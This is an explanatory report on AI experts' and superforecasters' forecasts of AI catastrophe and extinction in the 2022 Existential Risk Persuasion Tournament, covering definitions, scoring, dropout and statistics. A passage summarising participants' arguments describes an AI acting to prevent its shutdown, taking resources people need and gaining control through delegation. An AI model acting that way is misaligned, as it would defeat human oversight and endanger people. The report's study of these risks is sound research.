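# AI experts' forecasts of AI catastrophe and extinction in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

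## Who counted as an AI expert, and what the experts were asked

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022, a group of AI specialists estimated how likely artificial intelligence was to kill a large part of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 12% for AI killing more than a tenth of the world's people and 3% for it killing everyone or nearly everyone. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on who predicts world events well, led the project with a team of economists and forecasting researchers.

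The tournament brought specialists in several global risks together with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions such as who will win a foreign election or what the price of gold will be. The superforecasters' median forecasts for AI catastrophe and extinction were 2.13% and 0.38%, far lower than the AI experts'. The tournament's name includes "persuasion" because FRI paid participants for good arguments as well as good forecasts, hoping that the two groups would move towards each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four months of discussion left both groups roughly where they began.

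### What counted as catastrophe and extinction

Earlier writing on AI risk used the word "risk" for anything from public annoyance with AI to human extinction, which made people's estimates hard to compare. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in an interview that his team spent about six months writing definitions for this reason (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

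The XPT defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For AI extinction, participants gave the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000", as quoted in a post Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI. They answered both questions for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

| Outcome before 2100 | AI catastrophe? | AI extinction? |
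|---|---|---|
| AI kills 5% of humanity in one year | No | No |
| AI kills 15% of humanity, spread evenly over 20 years | No | No |
| AI kills half of humanity in one year | Yes | No |
| AI kills all but 4,000 people in one year | Yes | Yes |
| Humans permanently lose control to AI and nobody dies | No | No |

An event that killed 5% of the world's roughly 8 billion people would cause 400 million deaths, far more than any war in history, but it would meet neither definition. FRI left climate change out of its catastrophe and extinction questions after climate experts advised that its harms would arrive too slowly to meet the threshold within the five-year window.

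The last case is the bigger problem for reading 3% or 12% as "the risk from AI". Many people who worry about AI worry chiefly about humanity losing control of the future, whether or not people survive. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which, as Hadshar points out, is strictly broader than anything the XPT asked about. A participant who expected AI systems to take over and leave people alive should have given a low answer to both XPT questions.

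The 12% forecast for catastrophe also includes the 3% forecast for extinction, because AI could hardly reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100 without killing a tenth of humanity within some five-year period. Adding the two would count extinction twice.

### The participants

There were 169 forecasters, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Some of FRI's own posts, Hadshar's included, give these totals the wrong way round. The table of results in the same post settles it, since it rests on answers from 88 superforecasters, and the expert categories in FRI's full report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), add up to 80:

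- 32 specialists in AI
- 15 general existential-risk experts, who study long-run threats to humanity as a whole
- 12 specialists in biological risk
- 12 specialists in nuclear risk
- 9 specialists in climate

AI had the largest group of experts because it had the most questions. In this report, "AI experts" always means these 32 people. When nuclear or biology specialists answered an AI question, FRI counted them as non-domain experts. It reported the answers of general existential-risk experts separately.

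FRI recruited these people by writing to academic departments, industry laboratories and organisations working on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. In the call for applicants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, FRI asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. Pay ranged from $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. A notice in *Open Thread 222* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people interested in forecasting and AI risk, also sought readers "familiar with x-risk".

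About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publication record and work history. When they disagreed, a third person decided after a group discussion. The sample ranged from well-published researchers at leading AI laboratories to graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists at think tanks.

A professional record in AI is a loose test of knowledge about AI catastrophe, because people can have one whether they have never thought about how AI might kill people or think about little else. In the discussion of the results at Astral Codex Ten, one worry was that some "AI experts" might be people who make robot arms and had never met the arguments about extinction. A tournament participant had nearly the opposite complaint, that most of those alarmed about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. Karger conceded to Rodriguez that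 "expert" is an amorphous concept and that FRI's group was "in many ways a convenience sample", made up of people who wanted to take part.

### The four stages

Every participant answered all the core questions about catastrophe and extinction, even the ones outside their own field. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much would be spent on the largest AI training runs, and could answer more of them.

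In the first stage, participants forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's forecasts. In the second, they joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. The expert teams mixed fields, so an AI specialist could be on a team with a virologist. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters could discuss the questions together. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own once more. Updating ended on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

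Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in all. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check yet

For questions that resolve in 2024 or 2030, FRI set money aside and promised bonuses under a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by stating their true beliefs. The same promise gives little incentive on questions about 2100, when most of the participants will be dead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already identified slow feedback as a basic obstacle to forecasting tournaments on such questions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

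FRI used reciprocal scoring. Alongside a personal forecast, each participant predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and was rewarded for the accuracy of those predictions. In an invented example about AI-caused extinction by 2100, Ana believes the risk is 10% and predicts a median of 4% for the experts and 0.5% for the superforecasters. Ben believes the risk is 0.1% and predicts 1% for the experts and 0.1% for the superforecasters. The actual medians were 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. If error is measured simply as distance in percentage points, Ana misses by 1 and 0.12, a total of 1.12, and Ben by 2 and 0.28, a total of 2.28. Ana therefore earns more, and neither forecaster's own estimate of the risk affects the result.

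The method is meant to make people look hard at the evidence a careful group is likely to weigh, by asking them to predict that group's verdict. How well it works therefore depends heavily on the group. Karger gives the example of predicting what a random person in New York thinks about a complex topic. Most people would do best to say 50%, whatever they thought themselves.

Experiments give some support to reciprocal scoring. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned people to different incentives on questions with checkable answers. Karger later described such an experiment with 1,500 members of the public in three groups of 500. One group stated its beliefs, another was paid for accuracy, and the third was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid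 one. But those were short-run questions, and nobody can yet run the same check on forecasts for 2100.

Hadshar's post lists incentives among the advantages of the XPT over ordinary surveys, and says that reciprocal scoring covered the forecasts for years after 2030. Karger is more precise: the payments depended on participants' predictions of other people's forecasts, while participants gave their own long-run beliefs without any incentive, and FRI's report concentrates on those beliefs. The AI experts therefore had no direct payment for accuracy when they gave the 3% and 12% forecasts, which in that respect resemble answers to an ordinary survey.

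### Selection and dropout

About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing human extinction, including by AI, as one of its main causes, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent over 200 hours on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. These percentages describe all 80 experts, and the shares among the 32 AI specialists may have differed.

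The experts' forecasts may run high because people willing to spend four months of spare time forecasting existential risks probably took those risks seriously to begin with. Karger replies that selection could have biased either group's forecasts in either direction. The most worried experts may have stayed away because they preferred to spend their time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told him they would not join because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, so the superforecasters who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

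Karger is right that the direction is uncertain, but the evidence for the two possibilities is uneven. The link to effective altruism was measured in the sample, whereas the missing alarmed experts are a conjecture and the missing sceptical superforecasters number only three. Karger is also reassured that the XPT experts' estimates are similar to those in earlier surveys of experts, but this helps only if those surveys did not attract the same kind of volunteer. He would have preferred to start from a defined population, as the research group AI Impacts does when it surveys published computer scientists, because readers can then at least see whom the respondents are meant to represent.

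Reportedly, 51% of the experts who signed up dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Avital Morris, in another post written with FRI, calls the tournament "a demanding multi-month marathon" for busy professionals.

FRI appears to have kept the answers of people who left the tournament early. A 19% dropout rate would leave about 72 of the 89 superforecasters, yet the published AI medians are based on 88, so at least 16 people who left must still be counted. Of the 32 AI experts, 30 are included in the catastrophe median and 29 in the extinction median, which is hard to reconcile with a 51% dropout rate unless FRI carried forward each person's last answer. The "final" medians of 3% and 12% therefore combine forecasts that people revised over four months with early forecasts that others never updated.

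Karger regards the dropout as a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but a small one for the overall level of the forecasts, because those who stayed changed little. This is only partly reassuring for the AI experts, whose median forecast for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% by the end. If those who left would have moved in the same direction as those who stayed, the final median would have been somewhat below 3% with full participation.

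Some participants described their experience at Astral Codex Ten, mostly in unflattering terms. One, who had found the tournament through the blog and claimed no relevant qualifications, answered the whole first stage carefully but lost interest when nobody on the team started a discussion. This person asked to withdraw and never learned whether FRI had used the answers. Another, whom FRI apparently counted as a superforecaster, denied being one and said that only about a third of the group took part in the debate. A biology expert reported that on AI questions "I just went with what everyone else was predicting". Copying other forecasts in this way would have affected the non-domain experts' medians but not the AI experts'.

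These comments come from a handful of volunteers, and people with a grievance are more likely to write. But Karger, who followed the discussions as an administrator, saw the same range. Some exchanges struck him as incredibly good and others as "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand", and he could not say how common each kind was. He maintains that earlier studies of these risks got less engagement from their participants, and that any such study can be criticized for too little effort. FRI nevertheless dropped the four months of online debate from its next large study, on nuclear risk, and gave 100 experts a survey instead.

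## The AI experts' medians and the spread behind them

The AI experts' figures of 12% for AI catastrophe and 3% for AI extinction are medians, so half of the experts gave a higher answer and half a lower one. Hadshar lists the medians for all three dates, shown here with rough 1-in-X equivalents.

| Outcome | Experts answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 30 | 0.35% (1 in 286) | 5% (1 in 20) | 12% (1 in 8) |
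| AI extinction | 29 | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 1.1% (1 in 91) | 3% (1 in 33) |

Each forecast covers the whole period up to its date, so the 12% by 2100 includes the 5% by 2050. If the medians are taken at face value, very little of the risk falls before 2030 and more than half falls after 2050.

The AI experts' medians for AI risk are easy to confuse with another pair of XPT figures. Experts of all kinds, including the nuclear, biology and climate specialists, gave medians of 20% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 6% for human extinction from any cause. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger first reports both pairs correctly but later gives 6% as the AI experts' forecast for AI extinction. Subtracting the AI experts' 3% from the 6% doesn't show what experts thought of the other risks, because the two medians come from different groups of people and FRI asked about extinction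 from any cause in a separate question instead of adding up the individual risks.

### How far apart the experts were

The anonymised forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute has put online, show little agreement behind the 3% median. Of the 29 AI experts who estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, 27 gave answers between 0.1% and near certainty. These were spread fairly evenly, in the sense that roughly as many fell between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. The other two answers were orders of magnitude lower.

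The AI experts' forecasts are even further apart for nearer dates. Their forecasts of extinction by 2030 span about ten orders of magnitude, as far apart as 1% and one in a trillion. This is probably partly because a forecast can't exceed 100% but can always be lower, and a date only eight years away pushes most forecasts towards zero. Two people who both regard extinction by 2030 as practically impossible may write 0.001% and 0.0000001%, which differ by a factor of 10,000, even though the two would agree on almost any decision. The disagreement about 2100 covers fewer orders of magnitude for most of the experts but matters much more, because someone who believes the risk is 0.1% and someone who believes it is 50% should want very different things done about it.

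The published statistics can make the forecasters seem closer to agreement than they were. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around the median was only about twice the lower end for superforecasters, about five times for the 15 general existential-risk experts, and about three times for the other experts. But these intervals estimate how much the median might have changed if FRI had recruited different people of the same sort, not how far apart the individual forecasts were.

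With 29 forecasts, a standard 95% interval for the median runs from the 9th-lowest answer to the 21st-lowest. If these 13 answers are close together, the interval will be narrow, even if the eight lowest answers were all one in a trillion and the eight highest were all 99%.

The AI experts' answers do not seem to have clustered so tightly. Suppose that 27 of them were spread evenly, in the sense described above, between 0.1% and nearly 100%, and the other two were far below. The median, the 15th answer, would then be about 2.4%, close to the actual 3%, and the interval would run from about 0.5% to 12%. This reconstruction from the shape of the distribution is rough, but it suggests that another 29 AI specialists recruited the same way could easily have had a median of 1% or 8%.

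### Median, mean and geometric mean

When forecasts differ this much, the choice of average can greatly change the result. For example, if five hypothetical experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.001%, 0.5%, 3%, 10% and 60%, their median forecast is 3% and their mean is 14.7%. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the five numbers and taking the fifth root, is just under 1%.

| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
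|---|---|---|---|
| The five as given | 3% | 14.7% | 0.98% |
| The lowest expert says one in a billion | 3% | 14.7% | 0.16% |
| The highest expert says 95% | 3% | 21.7% | 1.07% |

The most worried expert's forecast contributes 12 of the 14.7 percentage points in the mean. The lowest forecasts have the most influence on the geometric mean, and a single forecast of exactly zero would reduce it to zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are.

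Of the 163 participants who forecast the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, seven answered zero. Converting each of the other forecasts to a constant yearly risk from 2023 to 2100 gives a median of 0.0129% a year and a mean of 0.12%, about nine times as high. Over those 78 years, the median adds up to a total risk of about 1% and the mean to about 9%. These figures pool experts with superforecasters. The ratio of mean to median is probably smaller for the AI experts alone, because fewer of them gave tiny numbers.

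A much larger survey of AI researchers in 2023 found a comparable gap between the median and the mean. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered a question about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so quoting the mean makes the same researchers seem about three times as worried.

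FRI focuses on medians, which makes sense for describing what a typical expert believes. The median also limits the effect of careless answers. One participant recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

The mean is easiest to defend as a way to estimate expected harm. If each of the five invented experts is equally likely to be right about the risk, the overall probability of extinction is 14.7%, and a planner who uses 3% has in effect assumed that the expert at 60% is wrong. But trusting all five equally is a strong assumption when one expert's forecast makes up most of the total. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. This method did better than the mean and the median in two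 large evaluations, but neither evaluation could test it on anything like human extinction. For the XPT's AI experts, 3% is a fair summary of the middle of the group, but it is a poor substitute for the whole range when calculating expected losses.

### Forecasts that assume advanced AI arrives

A forecast for 2100 depends on whether very powerful AI will exist and what it would do. The main tournament did not ask about these separately, but FRI did in a survey afterwards. FRI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world to a comparable degree. It defined transformative AI as AI that raises world output in a single year to more than 15% above the previous record.

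| Question in the later comparison | AI experts' median | Experts answering |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 2% | 21 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 23 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 23 |
| Extinction by 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 23 |
| Extinction by 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 5% | 23 |

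The first row is 2% instead of 3% because it covers only the experts who also answered the later survey. The median expert in this group put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% if AGI arrives by 2070, three times as high as without that condition. Extending the forecast from 2100 to 2200 adds only one percentage point, so the typical expert seems to have expected most of the danger in the first decades after AGI.

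The increase from 2% to 6% may partly reflect the wording. The tournament's question defined extinction and named AI as its cause. The later question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of "human extinction" assuming that AGI had arrived, without defining extinction or naming AI as the cause. Some experts may therefore have included nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in their answers.

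The experts' medians on separate questions can't always be multiplied together as if they were one person's forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the AI experts' median for AGI arriving by 2050 as 46%, judged by whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it exists. Someone who held that forecast and a 6% chance of extinction given AGI by 2070 would have to put extinction at 2.8% or more, because 46% of 6% is 2.8% and AGI might also arrive between 2050 and 2070. The experts' median for extinction was 2%, so a person who gave all three answers would be contradicting themselves, at least if "AGI" and "extinction" meant the same thing each time.

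A group can produce these medians even if everyone in it is consistent. In the invented example below, each person thinks AI can cause extinction only if AGI arrives, so each multiplies the first two numbers to get the third.

| | Chance of AGI | Chance of extinction if AGI arrives | Chance of AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Dev | 50% | 6% | 3% |
| Eli | 10% | 20% | 2% |
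| Median | 50% | 6% | 2% |

Half of 6% is 3%, but the median in the last column is 2%. Dev has the median forecast in the first two columns and Eli has it in the third, so the bottom row does not describe any one person's beliefs. Another problem with the real figures is that only five AI experts answered the AGI question, while 21 and 23 answered the extinction questions.

The remedy is to do the arithmetic for each person first and then take the median. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a 2026 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did this with a different group of AI experts, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel forecast the probability of an AI catastrophe, with the same death threshold as in the XPT, under different assumptions about how far AI would advance by 2030. In the slow scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant, the median forecasts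 were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, they were 1%, 5% and 10%. FRI then divided each expert's forecast for an AI catastrophe by their forecast for a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was about 30% in the slow scenario and about two-thirds in the rapid one.

Even the rapid-progress figure of 10% by 2100 is slightly below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without any assumption about progress. This suggests that 12% was fairly high for AI specialists, and that a forecast with no stated assumption about progress can hide a fivefold difference between scenarios. The panels had different members, so the lower figure does not show that individual experts became less worried.

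### Whether the question format produced the numbers

A more basic objection is that people asked for a percentage tend to think of numbers between 1 and 99, and that small percentages may mean little more than "unlikely". FRI found evidence of this when it surveyed 912 college graduates from outside the tournament. When asked for percentages, they gave medians of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

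FRI then asked the same sample about extinction in a different format. It showed people ten events with known or estimated probabilities, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to give the chance of extinction as "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI extinction fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

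The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which caused the fall. The examples clearly contributed, though. In a follow-up, FRI removed the rarest events from the list, and Karger reports that several people chose the lowest number left. They may have meant that the risk was as small as the form allowed. If so, 1 in 30 million is no better a measure of people's beliefs than 2% was.

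The 1-in-X format has its own faults. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies over percentages for risks below 1%, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because some readers mistake the bigger number for the bigger risk. FRI's list of examples consisted of such figures.

Examples of rare events can also raise a forecast. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the answer he gave as correct, about 1 in 50,000. This is a single case, and unlike AI extinction, stings have a death rate that people can look up. But it shows that reference points can inform a forecast as well as bias it.

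The XPT's background material for the AI questions included Toby Ord's 10% estimate for existential catastrophe from AI and a forecast by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. One participant, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others saw these estimates as the pessimists' position and did not want to go above them. If the AI experts did this, it would have lowered their forecasts.

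It is unclear how much of this applies to the AI experts. An FRI employee, speaking in a personal capacity, argued that the format probably affected them less than the public, because most of them had already thought about these risks and arrived with a view. That is plausible, especially for people who work on AI risk and had given estimates before, but less convincing for machine-learning specialists who had never estimated the probability of extinction before the tournament.

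Even if a change of format affected the AI experts less than the public, the effect could still be large, because the public's forecast shifted by a factor of more than half a million. A factor of only 1,000 would turn the experts' 3% into about 1 in 33,000. The experts' very small numbers for 2030 don't show that their forecast for 2100 would hold up under a different format. The public also gave a very small number for 2030, a median of 0.001% for AI extinction, and its forecast for 2100 still collapsed under the second format.

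Karger said in September 2024 that FRI had not yet tried the 1-in-X version with experts or superforecasters, and it does not appear to have published such a test since. He described an experiment, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, that was testing ways to ask about rare events whose true frequency researchers already know. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the result would hold.

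## How the AI experts differed from other risk experts and superforecasters

The 15 general existential-risk experts disagreed less than the AI experts did about the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their forecasts spanned only one or two orders of magnitude, with almost no outliers. Most of the AI experts' forecasts spanned about three, and two were far lower. But the general experts, too, disagreed widely about extinction by 2030.

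The existential risk experts' closer agreement about 2100 is weak evidence that they knew something the AI experts did not. Two of the 29 AI experts were outliers, and if outliers were equally common among existential risk experts, a group of 15 would contain none about a third of the time. Existential risk experts also tend to know the same arguments and published estimates, most of which look about a century ahead. This shared reading may have made their forecasts for 2100 more similar while giving them little to go on for 2030.

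### The gap with superforecasters

The superforecasters were much less worried than the AI experts at every date. The medians below come from Hadshar.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 | 4.27 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 | 9.87 |
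| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.07 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.62 |

As the date gets later, the two groups' forecasts get closer in relative terms but further apart in percentage points. For extinction, the ratio of the AI experts' median to the superforecasters' falls from 200 for 2030 to 8 for 2100, while the gap in percentage points grows more than a hundredfold. Both groups see more risk over longer periods, but the superforecasters' median starts near zero and rises 3,800-fold, while the AI experts' rises 150-fold.

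The ratio between two forecasts shows roughly how strong the evidence would have to be to move someone from one to the other. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need to see evidence about eight times as likely in a world where AI goes on to cause extinction as in one where it does not. For the 2030 forecasts, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely.

The gap in percentage points determines how many lives the disagreement involves. Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk of AI extinction by a tenth in a world of 8 billion people. By 2030, the programme would save 800 lives on average under the superforecasters' median forecast and 160,000 under the AI experts'. By 2100, it would save about 3 million and 24 million, respectively. The two forecasts for 2100 are much closer as a ratio than those for 2030, but the difference between them involves over a hundred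 times as many lives.

Despite this gap, the groups' priorities were not very different. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. They also divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending money on these risks. In their final answers to that question, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin but did not think it deserved the most money overall. Consistent with this, they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

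### Are experts gloomier about everything?

Before the tournament, Karger thought the experts might be more worried than superforecasters about every risk, perhaps because they were worse at handling small probabilities. He told Rodriguez and Harris that the forecasts for natural causes of extinction, such as asteroid impacts and solar flares, were evidence against this. Both groups put the risk by 2100 at about 0.004%.

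That result rules out uniform pessimism, but experts may still be gloomier about the danger they chose to study, either because they know more about it or because worry drew them to the field. Nuclear specialists gave a 0.5% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100, about seven times the superforecasters' figure and close to the corresponding ratio for AI. The XPT had no group of asteroid or volcano specialists, so we can't use the forecasts of natural risks to test this explanation.

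Karger also points out that both groups could start from the same estimate of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, because scientists have millions of years of evidence. He says nobody has a comparable record for nuclear or AI extinction, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement of how the world works. Participants' beliefs about different risks were also correlated, which suggests to him that some people generally see civilisation as more fragile than others do.

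### Different expectations of AI

The groups disagreed less about AI's future abilities than about their consequences, and both expected very capable AI well before 2100. The experts' median forecast for the arrival of an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050.

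The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the economy. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger explains that someone can expect impressive AI and still expect regulation and slow adoption to spread its effects over decades. The superforecasters' low growth forecast therefore seems to reflect their views about institutions as much as their views about technology.

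If the groups disagreed about extinction only because they disagreed about whether and when AGI will arrive, the disagreement should disappear when everyone assumes the same arrival date. FRI's survey after the tournament allows a rough test, because 78 superforecasters answered the same conditional questions as the AI experts.

| Question in the later comparison | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
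|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 reduces the ratio of the AI experts' median to the superforecasters' only from 9 to 6. Extending the period to 2200 reduces it further, because the superforecasters' median triples while the AI experts' barely changes. The typical superforecaster, unlike the typical AI expert, seems to have expected the danger to grow slowly after AGI.

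The conditional questions did not name AI as the cause of extinction, and this matters even more for the superforecasters' figures. Hadshar describes their forecasts as more than quadrupling if AGI arrives, from 0.225% to 1%, but their median in the main tournament for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1%. Those who answered the question literally may not have raised their forecasts at all. The wording may also have made the groups look closer than they were, since any risk from war or disease that both included would bring the ratio between their forecasts nearer to one.

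### The arguments on each side

Each XPT team summarized its members' main arguments, and Hadshar's post brings these summaries together. Karger cautions that such summaries passed through FRI's analysts, who had to find patterns in millions of words.

Much of the discussion was about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The more worried forecasters argued that safety research was advancing more slowly than AI itself, that companies had too little reason to pay for it, and that humanity might get only a few attempts at alignment if AI improved suddenly. They thought an AI system could kill people without hating them. It might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, use up resources that people need, or cool the planet to suit its own machinery. People might also be killed in a conflict between several AI systems.

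The less worried forecasters replied that AI systems would have no ill intent, that the field of AI safety was growing, and that AI could help with the research. They also suggested that an AI system in need of resources might look for them in space. The point about ill intent doesn't answer the worried forecasters' argument, which didn't rely on malice. The point about AI helping with safety research is stronger, though it assumes that people can trust the AI systems doing the work.

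The two sides also disagreed about whether people would hand over control to AI. One side expected regulation to work, and expected governments and companies to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious. The other side expected organisations to hand over control for the sake of efficiency, because those that let AI run their operations would outcompete those that did not, and each step would seem reasonable at the time.

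Forecasters also disagreed about how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone. Worried forecasters mentioned engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains, tiny self-replicating machines and technologies not yet invented. They added that AI might need to succeed only once. Sceptics thought the logistics would be extremely difficult. They argued that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down, and that the rest of humanity would fight back.

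The sceptics' point about remote populations is a good reason to think extinction much less likely than a catastrophe, but it can't explain most of the disagreement between the groups. An AI catastrophe requires the death of only a tenth of humanity, which could happen without remote populations dying. The AI experts' median probability of one by 2100 was still nearly six times the superforecasters'.

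### Four months of debate

The discussion changed few people's forecasts. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 halved to 3% over the tournament, but it was still eight times the superforecasters' median at the end.

Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were impartially weighing evidence about the distant future, but easier to understand if participants were looking for support for their existing beliefs, knowing that nobody could embarrass them with the results. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

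The second finding suggests that the most worried participants misjudged how many people shared their view, but the first has a more innocent explanation. Anyone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities should give moderate forecasts for the next few years and high ones for 2100, whether or not anyone ever checks their accuracy.

Some participants gave more practical reasons. By the time the experts and superforecasters met, they had already been working for months, and posting in the joint discussions was optional. One doubted that anyone could settle such complex questions in comment threads and wanted video calls instead. Another admitted being unprepared in 2022 to explain why AI was "underhyped", after spending so much time among people who took this for granted.

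### A second attempt in 2023

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller project to test whether better debate would help. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants for eight weeks. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the XPT who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, whom the team expected to put the chance above 10%. Recruitment began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

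The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from organisations including the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered human extinction and any collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

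| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

FRI chose participants for their disagreement, so the distance between the groups doesn't show how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general. The more important result is how little that distance changed. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, which brought the groups slightly closer. Part of this movement came from the news, since three of the six gave the reaction of governments and the public to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had come out in March, and politicians had begun to talk about regulation.

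Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants could summarise each other's arguments well, which they take as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. This is better evidence than the XPT could provide, though the concerned participants put in less than half as much time as the sceptics.

The two sides also disagreed widely about less extreme outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%. So here too, the difficulty of killing the last survivors accounted for only a small part of the disagreement.

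### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The team turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for closer study.

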